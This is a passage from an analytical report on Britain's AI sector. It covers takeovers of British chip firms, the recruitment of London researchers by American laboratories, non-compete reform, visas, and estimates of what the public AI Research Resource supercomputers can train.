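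Ministers have used the Act most forcefully against buyers with links to China. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, to sell most of its stake in a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. Buyers from friendly countries have had an easier time. Graphcore, based in Bristol, designed AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. Investors had put in about $700 million and valued it at around $2.8 billion in 2020, but it sold too few chips, and in July 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank bought it, reportedly for about $600 million. The sale needed clearance because advanced computing hardware is among the 17 areas. It went ahead, and ministers published no order attaching conditions. Blocking it would have kept Graphcore British on paper but short of money, unless the government or a British investor had been willing to pay instead.

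SoftBank had already bought Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone, for about £24 billion in 2016. It gave legally binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to double its British workforce within five years. It could give these under the Takeover Code because Arm was a listed company. They were not available for DeepMind, which was private. SoftBank met the commitments, which then expired. It had meanwhile agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, but the deal collapsed in February 2022 after competition authorities in several countries objected and British ministers ordered a review on security grounds. Ministers then lobbied for Arm to list its shares in London, but SoftBank chose New York in 2023. Binding undertakings can evidently keep jobs and a head office in Britain for a fixed term, but the owner still makes larger decisions,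 such as where to list the company.

In a wider roadmap for British AI, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, suggested a "Strategic AI Capability" label that would tie critical firms to Britain before a buyer appears. At that stage, the government has more to offer a young company, such as compute, investment or a first contract, and can ask for something in return. By the time it reviews a takeover, the founders and investors already want to sell, often because the money is running out.

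The company's investors would bear the cost, because any restriction on selling to foreigners removes the richest likely buyers and lowers the value of the shares. Founders who could raise money freely elsewhere would therefore accept the label only if it brought them something of comparable value. For DeepMind in 2013, that would have meant compute on Google's scale and hundreds of millions of pounds a year, when the British government was offering technology companies little more than tax relief.

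## How foreign laboratories hire London's researchers

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 to get its researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies have since built up London offices by hiring people individually. The National Security and Investment Act gives ministers no power over this kind of recruitment.

A typical recruit begins with a doctorate at UCL, Imperial, Oxford or Cambridge. For about four years the student lives on a tax-free stipend of a little over £20,000 a year, writes a few papers and runs experiments on between one and a few dozen chips. Many students spend a summer as interns at DeepMind or another large company, where they can try ideas on far more chips, and some receive a job offer. Those who stay in a university after the doctorate usually start on about £45,000 to £55,000 a year, in a post that lasts two or three years. They can publish what they like,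 which DeepMind's staff can no longer always do.

### The new offices

DeepMind is still by far the largest of the American-owned laboratories in Britain, with about 2,000 staff, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It had only about 30 researchers there and declined to say how many it would add. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reports that by April the company had about 200 London staff across all roles and had leased an office for more than 500. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease, lists customer support, policy, marketing and sales among the teams that will work there, alongside research and engineering.

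Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London when it announced a larger office there in April. About 60 of them were AI safety researchers, according to a post by its regional head, Pip White, reported in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). The company was advertising about 40 London jobs around that time, including 12 in AI research and engineering and seven in sales, according to City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k*.

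If both companies fill their offices, they will employ about 1,300 people in London, 900 more than in April 2026, though many of the new employees will not be researchers. The Next Web reports that other American firms are coming too, including the coding-tool maker Cursor, the data company Databricks and the video start-up Runway. It also reports that AI firms leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in the whole of 2025. At the density of OpenAI's new office, the space leased in those four months would hold about 3,200 people.

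Ministers encouraged this hiring. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called OpenAI's plan a "huge vote of confidence", according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026).

### Pay and shares

In 2025 Anthropic advertised a salary of £225,000 to £340,000 for a London research engineer in reinforcement learning. Founders, recruiters and investors told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that start-ups might pay £90,000 to £200,000 for similar work. By 2026 the top of Anthropic's advertised range had nearly doubled.

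| Employer and job | Annual pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| London university, first research post | about £45,000–£55,000 | none |
| European start-up, AI engineer, 2025 | £90,000–£200,000 | usually options |
| OpenAI in London, some software and infrastructure jobs, 2026 | up to about £450,000 | yes |
| Anthropic in London, research engineer, 2025 | £225,000–£340,000 | yes |
| Anthropic in London, research engineer, 2026 | up to £630,000 | yes |

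Only six vacancies were in the group with pay of up to £630,000, and few new PhDs would get one. But high pay at Anthropic extends well beyond a few stars. Its British subsidiary's staff costs were almost £560,000 per employee, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, an article about accounts the company filed in 2025. That average covers everyone on the British payroll, though it includes pensions and social security contributions, so salaries were lower.

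Start-ups usually try to make up the difference with share options. Suppose an engineer takes £200,000 from a start-up instead of £630,000 from Anthropic. Over the four years in which employees typically earn their options, the engineer gives up £1.72 million in salary. Options over 1% of the start-up cover that only if the company's value rises by £172 million. If the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance of any payout, the rise has to be £1.72 billion. These figures leave out tax, later share issues that shrink the 1%, and the shares Anthropic would also have granted.

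The tax system helps smaller companies a little. Under the Enterprise Management Incentives scheme, their employees generally pay capital gains tax on the profit from options, at a lower rate than the income tax due on shares from a large employer. But the scheme's limit on a company's gross assets has been £120 million since April 2026, so a start-up with enough cash to train a frontier model does not qualify.

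Founders told City AM that matching the American salaries was becoming close to impossible. Some start-ups now hire outside London, or recruit physicists and mathematicians and train them. Training can work well for many jobs, but it takes time and requires someone in the company who knows enough to teach.

### Where DeepMind's staff go

DeepMind has lost hiring share to the newer laboratories. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%, according to Zeki figures from August 2026 that Nolan reports. Unless total hiring in the region grew to about 2.6 times its earlier level, DeepMind hired fewer people there in 2025–26 than in 2022–23.

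Zeki estimates that DeepMind's worldwide research and engineering workforce has grown by 27% a year, OpenAI's by 97% and Anthropic's by 152%. Four years at those rates would multiply DeepMind's workforce by 2.6, OpenAI's by 15 and Anthropic's by 40, although the two younger companies started from a very small base. In spring 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but by summer 2026 it was hiring only about two.

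Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went from one American company to another. The remaining 40% includes everyone who joined a start-up, founded one or returned to a university.

The number of DeepMind staff who specialise in language models or in multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, is probably still rising, although Nolan also reports a net loss of these specialists. They made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, but with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 of them for every 19 it lost. Their share of its staff may be falling.

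None of these figures is for London alone, and Zeki excludes managers, who probably include some of the people most likely to found companies. Current and former staff told Nolan that rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public contributed to the departures. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

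*UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026) reports a separate count by the data company Evertrace, which found 112 DeepMind alumni who had launched a start-up since the second quarter of 2025. Seventy were in the United States, 28 in the UK and nine elsewhere in Europe. The published breakdown does not give a location for the other five. These are counts of people, although the headline refers to start-ups, so Britain gained fewer than 28 start-ups if some of its founders started a company together.

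Some of the 70 founders may already have been working in America. Many DeepMind employees have worked in California since the merger with Google Brain, and most of them would naturally start a company there. To show how many founders left London, Evertrace would have to report where each one worked before leaving DeepMind. Its co-founder Jacob Houlberg also says that this "is not a wave of generic foundation-model startups", because many of the companies apply AI to particular industries.

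### Notice periods and non-competes

Someone who wants to leave DeepMind's London office to start a company may have to wait a long time, first through a notice period and then under a non-compete clause. During the notice period, which begins when they resign, they remain employed, but the employer can put them on gardening leave for some or all of it, which means paying them to stay at home. The non-compete clause takes effect after the job ends and bars them from joining or founding a rival for a fixed time, often without pay.

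Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that DeepMind imposed non-competes of six months on some engineers working on Gemini and up to a year on some senior researchers, and kept paying them while the clauses applied. Google replied that it used such clauses selectively. Lyon (2026) reports in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* that notice periods at finance and large technology companies can be as long as 18 months.

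A founder's delay begins while they are still employed, before any non-compete takes effect. An employee owes the employer loyalty until the contract ends, even on gardening leave, and cannot run a competing company or recruit colleagues for it. Writing code for the new company is also risky because the old employer may own it. David Silver became a director of Ineffable Intelligence only in January 2026, after he had formally left DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that a friend had helped to get the company going until then, and stopped being a registered "person with significant control" a month later. The article does not say whether Silver's contract explains the timing, but anyone still employed by DeepMind would have had good reason to wait.

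A long wait also leaves an engineer's knowledge out of date. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so an engineer who spends twelve months at home comes back to much larger training runs. Anthropic can agree to hire someone a year ahead, but a start-up with 18 months of cash usually cannot.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. But *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) explains that the loser of a case generally pays the winner's legal costs, and that many people comply with clauses a court might reject. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, which typically lasts around six months.

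California does not enforce non-compete clauses. An engineer at Google in Mountain View can resign and start a rival company almost immediately, while a colleague on the same project in London may have to wait a year. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. But he compared only two places, which differed in many other ways, and the department's working paper also cites evidence that non-competes encourage employers to train staff.

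### Where reform stands

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised to limit non-competes to three months, but it never legislated. The 2025 working paper reopened the question, with options including a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit. One version of the time limit would allow clauses of up to six months at companies with fewer than 250 employees and up to three months at larger ones. That would suit a start-up that wanted to recruit from DeepMind and keep its own engineers.

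The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, replied in February 2026 with its own *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. It recommended banning the clauses for lower earners and limiting their length for everyone else, partly because well-paid people can negotiate better terms and more easily afford a few months without work. This distinction is reasonable for employees' welfare but does less for start-ups, because a non-compete clause delays their hiring just as long when the engineer is well paid.

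In September 2026, founders stepped up their campaign against non-compete clauses with a letter to Andy Burnham. In the letter, which Lyon quotes, the heads of fast-growing companies including Synthesia and ElevenLabs called the clauses "a classic collective action problem". Each employer wants to hire freely from its rivals but keep its own staff, so none has much reason to drop the clauses alone. In a survey by the lobby group Enterprise Britain, 87% of scale-up bosses named non-competes as a barrier to hiring. The group was campaigning for reform, so the figure probably overstates how often the clauses affect who gets hired.

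On 9 October Burnham promised legislation on non-compete clauses, saying that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would also look at long notice periods (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). Within days, finance and consulting lobbies urged ministers to reform the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later that month gave employers little further clarity on the government's employment law priorities (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

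Narayan's point about notice periods may matter more than the ban on non-competes. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects employers to turn to gardening leave instead. Paying someone a year's salary not to work is a serious expense for most companies, but Google can easily afford it for the few people it most wants to keep away from competitors. A law that didn't limit notice periods might therefore change little at DeepMind.

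A stronger law would also help American laboratories hire from one another, and they already take most of the researchers who leave DeepMind, according to Zeki's figures. Start-ups would probably gain proportionally more, because they are less able to wait, but reform alone would not keep anyone in a British company.

### Researchers and engineers

London's research strength may also be the wrong kind for building a large language model. Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta, says training one is closer to engineering than to research. A city can therefore have many people who publish excellent papers but very few who have kept a large training run going.

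Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports that, over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a doctoral student using 64 chips would have one stop about once a month and could just restart the job. A company using 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, so its engineers have to save the model's state often, find the faulty part quickly and restart without leaving the other chips idle.

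Employers' behaviour supports Taylor. City AM reports that some of the highest salaries in London are for people who build and train large language models. Anthropic is looking for such people in the city, and its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for someone to make sure its frontier models "train reliably, efficiently, and at scale".

But the distinction is less sharp than Taylor makes it. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about four times as much data as the much larger Gopher. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute and performed better. Working out how to divide compute between parameters and data was research, and it was worth more than any improvement in reliability could have been. The work also required people who could train hundreds of models.

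DeepMind's London staff did much of that work, so the city has people with the right experience, though most of them already work for American companies. Hiring more university researchers would not have been enough to create a British frontier company, for the reason Taylor gives. But that does not mean Britain lacked the engineers altogether, and a founder with enough money and chips could have tried to hire some away from DeepMind.

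### Drain or enlargement

Foreign offices do the clearest harm when they hire from British start-ups. In August 2025 Anthropic recruited all three co-founders of Humanloop, a London company that made tools for testing AI applications, along with most of its staff. The Next Web reports a warning from Erevena, an executive-search firm, that the expansion of American labs is making senior people harder for local start-ups to hire. Salaries are also evidence of a shortage, though recruiters have an interest in exaggerating it.

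The 900 extra places at OpenAI and Anthropic equal less than 3% of the 34,370 AI authors and inventors whom Zeki counted in the UK, but the number is large compared with the pool of people who can train frontier models. City AM reports that insiders believe only a few hundred researchers worldwide can build advanced systems at scale, so losing ten of them could cripple a young company.

Foreign laboratories' offices can shrink or enlarge London's supply of researchers, depending on where their recruits come from. A DeepMind engineer who moves to OpenAI only swaps one American employer for another. Someone who comes from abroad, or who would otherwise have gone to California, adds to the supply. British companies may benefit later, because Anthropic's London office could give engineers experience of large training runs, which only DeepMind used to offer in the city. However, DeepMind took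 years to produce a large number of founders, and the newer offices have only just started.

For now, local start-ups are probably losing more than they gain. That could well reverse over ten years if enough people leave the American offices and can raise the money to build something in Britain.

### Visas, relocation and university grants

Visas affect who comes to London and what they can do there. The Global Talent visa suits established researchers. Applicants normally need an endorsement or a recognised prize but no job offer, and holders can change employers or found a company. The Skilled Worker visa depends on sponsorship by one employer. If the job ends, the holder usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, switch visas or leave. This limit makes it very hard for an engineer on the visa to sit out a six-month non-compete in Britain or resign to start a company.

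Visa costs also fall unevenly. At 2025 rates, fees and health charges for a five-year Global Talent visa came to about £5,900 for one adult and £21,000 for a couple with two children. A large laboratory will readily pay that, but it is a substantial expense for a doctoral student or a company with five employees. In June 2025 the government announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund to cover relocation and research costs for 60 to 80 people across the sciences over five years. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, not much more than Anthropic's top London salary for one year.

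In June 2026 ministers also announced up to £60 million over six years for two university-led AI laboratories, plus access to compute worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. UCL leads SOFAIR, which will look for new designs for open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, which will study ways for AI to learn without vast central computers. Jakob Foerster, who runs BOLD, says Britain cannot win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies.

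The original plan was to fund one laboratory with £40 million. This became two laboratories sharing £60 million, an average of £30 million each. The funding body, UKRI, initially committed only about £8 million to each and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. Even the full £60 million is £10 million a year, about what Anthropic's British subsidiary spends on 18 employees at its reported average cost.

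The grants strengthen research, where Britain is already strong, but will give few people experience of very large training runs. They make more sense as a bet that a new method will make such runs less important. Each laboratory must spend £2 million on at least ten doctoral students. That is up to £200,000 a student, or about four months of Anthropic's top salary. The first of those students will probably finish around 2030, and the American offices will be free to hire them.

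## Public supercomputers and what they can train

An engineer who leaves DeepMind to start a company loses access to Google's chips. The British government offers a partial replacement, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers on which universities, public bodies and start-ups can get free time. This is generous for a small company, but each of the leading American laboratories has more than a hundred times the computing power of the AIRR's largest machine.

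### The machines

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 with a conventional processor. The local power supply determined its size, as McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) describe in *Isambard-AI*. In July 2023 officials were looking for somewhere to put a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol had a car park on a science park with up to five megawatts of power available, and it proposed a machine with 3,000 chips. The government asked for as many chips as five megawatts could run.

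The largest GPU systems in Britain before then had a few hundred older chips each. Bristol signed a contract with the computer maker HPE in October 2023, and the first 168 chips were running by the following March in a prefabricated data centre. The team expected to finish the machine by the end of 2024, but it did not fully launch until July 2025. The government spent £225 million on it (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). The Bristol team estimated in 2024 that power and staff would bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years of service.

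Cambridge has the other two machines, Dawn and Zenith. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. Zenith, which Dell built with AMD, opened in June 2026, cost £36 million and is about six times as fast as Dawn, according to Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*. In January, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised a sixfold increase in supercomputing capacity in *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026). That matches Zenith's gain over Dawn, but the AIRR as a whole grew much less. The University of Bristol put Isambard-AI and Dawn together at 23 "AI exaFLOPS", the government's preferred unit, including 21 from Isambard-AI. If Dawn supplies the other two, Zenith adds about 12, and the whole AIRR grew by about half.

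The AIRR's three machines are in two cities and use chips from three manufacturers, which need different software. A developer could not easily spread one large training run across them, so the capacity of Isambard-AI alone limits what the AIRR can train.

The TOP500 list of supercomputers, which ministers like to quote, is a poor guide to how well Britain's public machines can train AI. It ranks machines by a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits weather forecasting better than AI, and most of the big American laboratories' clusters do not appear on it. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th on the list in November 2025 to 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

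### Who gets time

The AIRR grants time in GPU hours, and most routes open to newcomers offer small grants. The Gateway route, for people who have not used such machines before, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to run about five chips continuously. Small and medium-sized companies can get 20,000 hours through Rapid Access, enough for about nine chips over the same period.

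Larger grants come through occasional competitions. One for AI in science, which closed in December 2025, offered grants of between 200,000 and one million GPU hours, according to C2D3's *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, raised the maximum to 1.4 million but offered only about eight million hours in total, enough for five grants of that size. Applicants had to review one another's proposals, and officials could use a partly random draw to choose among the good ones.

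The conditions suit a research project better than a company's main product. The open access call favoured fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, although it also allowed early work on AI products. Officials can pause a user's access to make room for urgent national needs. Subsidy law also limits how much of a company's project the free compute can cover. For a small company developing a product, the limit is 45% of eligible costs, so the company must contribute about £1.22 for every £1 of compute. For earlier-stage industrial research, the limit is 70%, so it must contribute only about 43p.

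The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed dedicated computing time to two public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which passes its share on to the companies it supports. The Sovereign AI Unit is the most promising route for a start-up that wants to train a large model. Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre, names Ineffable Intelligence and Prima Mente among the early recipients of the unit's support. Prima Mente is training biological models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

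Universities are still the heaviest users. Salmon describes an official evaluation by the consultants London Economics, which counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. People who receive free computer time have reason to speak well of it, but the range of projects suggests that the AIRR is relieving a shortage of compute in British research, as its designers intended. To do this well, it has to divide its time among hundreds of groups, while a frontier developer would want all of it.

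### How long a frontier run would take

The first section's rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D, gives the size of a training run from its parameters and tokens. A second formula turns the size into a running time:

T = C ÷ (n × p × u)

T is the time in seconds, C the number of operations, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u the share of that peak the developer achieves. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips, so u is always well below one.

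Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training, according to Nvidia's specification. A skilled team could realistically sustain 40% of that peak, since Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model. Isambard-AI could therefore sustain about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The machine would need about 7.3 years to complete a run of that size, which is longer than its expected life of five or six years.

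Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, and some undisclosed training runs since then have probably been larger. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. A run of that size would take Isambard-AI more than 70 years.

But a developer may not need the largest run to reach the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Even so, the disclosure means Isambard-AI is a good deal closer to being useful for frontier work than the Grok 4 comparison suggests.

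| Training run | Estimated size (FLOP) | All of Isambard-AI, 16-bit | All of Isambard-AI, 8-bit at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's largest listed model, mid-2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9 months | 4 months |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 17 months | 9 months |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 years | 3.6 years |

The estimates for individual models are uncertain. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but it thinks anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ is likely. The times assume that no chip fails and that nobody else uses the machine.

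Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told TechInformed that with Isambard "we can now train those kinds of models here in the UK", meaning large language models. He is right about models the size of Mistral's, but to train a model the size of a recent Claude, a British company would need the entire machine for almost a year and a half for the final run alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research, and other laboratories show the same pattern. If the preparatory work takes at least as much compute as the final run, the whole project would occupy Isambard-AI for about three years, and the model would be far behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

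A developer with a small machine cannot make up for its size by training for longer, because chips and training methods keep improving. If the AIRR meets its 2030 target of 20 times Isambard-AI's speed, and does so with a single machine, a run the size of Grok 4's would take that machine about four and a half months. A team that started the run on Isambard-AI in January 2027 would finish in spring 2034, while a team that waited for the new machine and started in January 2030 would finish in May 2030. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but the benefit of waiting for better chips and methods limits how much further developers can extend them.

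### What lower precision changes

An H100 chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, because each number takes up half the space. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and the larger rounding errors can build up over trillions of operations and ruin a training run. Developers who train in 8-bit therefore keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision, so they get less than twice the speed.

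DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used mostly 8-bit arithmetic to train its V3 model in 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the run comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU hours for this stage, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed above for 16-bit training. The slower connections and the model's unusual design explain part of the shortfall, and 8-bit arithmetic surely reduced the GPU hours needed. Still, the shortfall is a good reason to treat the last column of the table as a best case.

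At DeepSeek's pace, the whole of Isambard-AI could have finished that stage in about three weeks. The machine was large enough to train a model like V3, which was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out. However, DeepSeek's total left out its earlier research and experiments, and a British team would also have needed the expertise.

The government's figure of 21 exaFLOPS for Isambard-AI is much higher than the speed the machine would reach in ordinary training. Divided among its 5,448 chips, the figure comes to nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about four times a chip's 16-bit peak. Counting in 8-bit arithmetic accounts for one doubling. The other doubling matches the gain from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications when half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Developers rarely train large language models that way. An ordinary 16-bit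 training run at 40% of peak gets about a tenth of the official figure.

### What a grant can train

One million GPU hours at the same 40% comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Grant | GPU hours | FLOP | Parameters, if trained on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.16 billion |
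| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.3 billion |
| Largest open access grant | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 22 billion |
| Whole open access budget, 2026 | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 130 billion |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 760 billion |

In a design like DeepSeek's, these are the parameters used for each token, and the full model could be many times larger. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which was well short of the frontier, needs 4.4 million GPU hours, more than three times the largest grant.

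A company can do much more with the grants if it starts from another developer's open-weight model. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens, of legal or medical text for example, takes about 15,000 GPU hours, which fits within a Rapid Access grant. A company using public compute can therefore adapt a foreign model much more easily than it can replace one. Cosine, a start-up in the Sovereign AI programme, is also training a coding model on British compute.

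The grants also don't give engineers much practice with very large runs. Spread over a year, 1.4 million GPU hours keeps 160 chips busy. A team could use the same hours in 11 days on the whole machine and learn far more about keeping thousands of chips working together. But open access projects have usage quotas, and hundreds of other users would have to stop work during the run.

### Demand from start-ups

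Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so it can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total. Meeting those requests would occupy the whole machine for about 17 months, leaving nothing for universities or the AI Security Institute.

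These requests are a poor measure of need because the computing time is free and applicants who expect officials to cut their requests have reason to ask for more. Some of the projects would also probably have lasted longer than a year. But the average request, about 335,000 GPU hours, is not extravagant for a company that trains models. In June the government responded by doubling the share of the AIRR that goes to start-ups in the programme. Until new machines arrive, most of the extra time must come from other users, although Zenith has added some capacity. London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that the new allocations were already beginning to strain that capacity.

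Technopolis, a second consultancy, gave the government much larger estimates. Salmon reports that it put current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals are hard to believe if they refer to Britain. Forty billion hours a year would keep more than 4.5 million H100s running continuously, over twice as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand. That share of its own total would be at least five billion hours a year, about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The survey behind the report is more useful for showing where people get their compute. Companies rely heavily on commercial cloud services, while academics do just under a third of their work on national machines.

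The AIRR has far less computing power than the American laboratories. According to Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million. Even so, OpenAI's chips provide as many GPU hours in 27 hours as Isambard-AI does in a year.

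OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of that compute, and a British company can rent it too. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised would buy about 370 million GPU hours, nearly eight years of Isambard-AI's entire output. The size of the public machines therefore cannot by itself explain why Britain has no frontier company. The machines matter most to a team with a good idea but no investors yet, which could well use a million free GPU hours to produce the evidence it needs to persuade them.

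### Edinburgh, cancelled and revived

The AIRR would probably be larger if ministers had kept to their first plan. In the autumn of 2023, Rishi Sunak's government chose Edinburgh for an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer, one that can do a billion billion 64-bit operations a second. Isambard-AI can do about a quarter of that. The government promised another £500 million for the AIRR. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour cancelled both, saying that its predecessors had never set the money aside, which the Conservatives disputed. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

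The £500 million mattered more to AI companies than the Edinburgh project, which got most of the attention. It was twice what the government spent on the first phase of the AIRR and would have paid for two more machines the size of Isambard-AI at the same price. Chips ordered in 2024 might have been in use by 2026, when the start-ups were applying.

The Spending Review of June 2025 revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The Compute Roadmap, published the next month, said the machine would open in early 2027 and projected a capacity that would have put it among the world's top five at the time. But in June 2026 the government still said it would launch the tender "soon". Isambard-AI took 21 months from contract to full launch, with a prefabricated building and a team that had just ordered a similar one. At the same pace, an Edinburgh contract signed in early 2027 would produce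 a working machine in late 2028.

The supercomputer meant to replace ARCHER2, the existing national machine, would be of limited help to a model developer. Its main job is to run high-precision simulations of things like the climate and new materials. Under the Roadmap, it would also handle some AI work, but British scientists already have plenty of other uses for it.

### The Compute Roadmap

The Roadmap's main promise for AI was to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. At Isambard-AI's price, the extra 399 exaFLOPS would cost about £4.3 billion. Zenith makes the target look more achievable. If it really provides 12 exaFLOPS for £36 million, £1 billion would buy about 330. But Zenith went into an existing centre, and a machine thirty times as large would need a new building and far more power.

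The Roadmap set aside most of its money for later years, with about £250 million for the first stage and about £750 million from 2027 onwards. Annual spending was to pass £300 million only in 2029. Officials also planned to buy computing time from commercial cloud providers, and this could be available sooner than a new supercomputer. They intended to build some of the machines in partnership with private companies.

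To grow twentyfold in five years, the AIRR must grow by about 80% a year. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If both trends hold, the AIRR will be much larger in 2030 but will have a smaller share of the world's AI compute. Meeting the target would let Britain repeat the largest known training run of 2025 about five years later, if officials put most of the new capacity in one place.

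The Roadmap defines an exaFLOP as a quintillion calculations a second but doesn't specify their precision, which weakens its target of 420 exaFLOPs. Newer Nvidia chips can do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, so officials could reach the target with about half as many of the same chips by counting in 4-bit instead of 8-bit. A target in H100-equivalents, or in GPU hours available for training, would be harder to meet just by changing the method of counting.

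### The AI Hardware Plan

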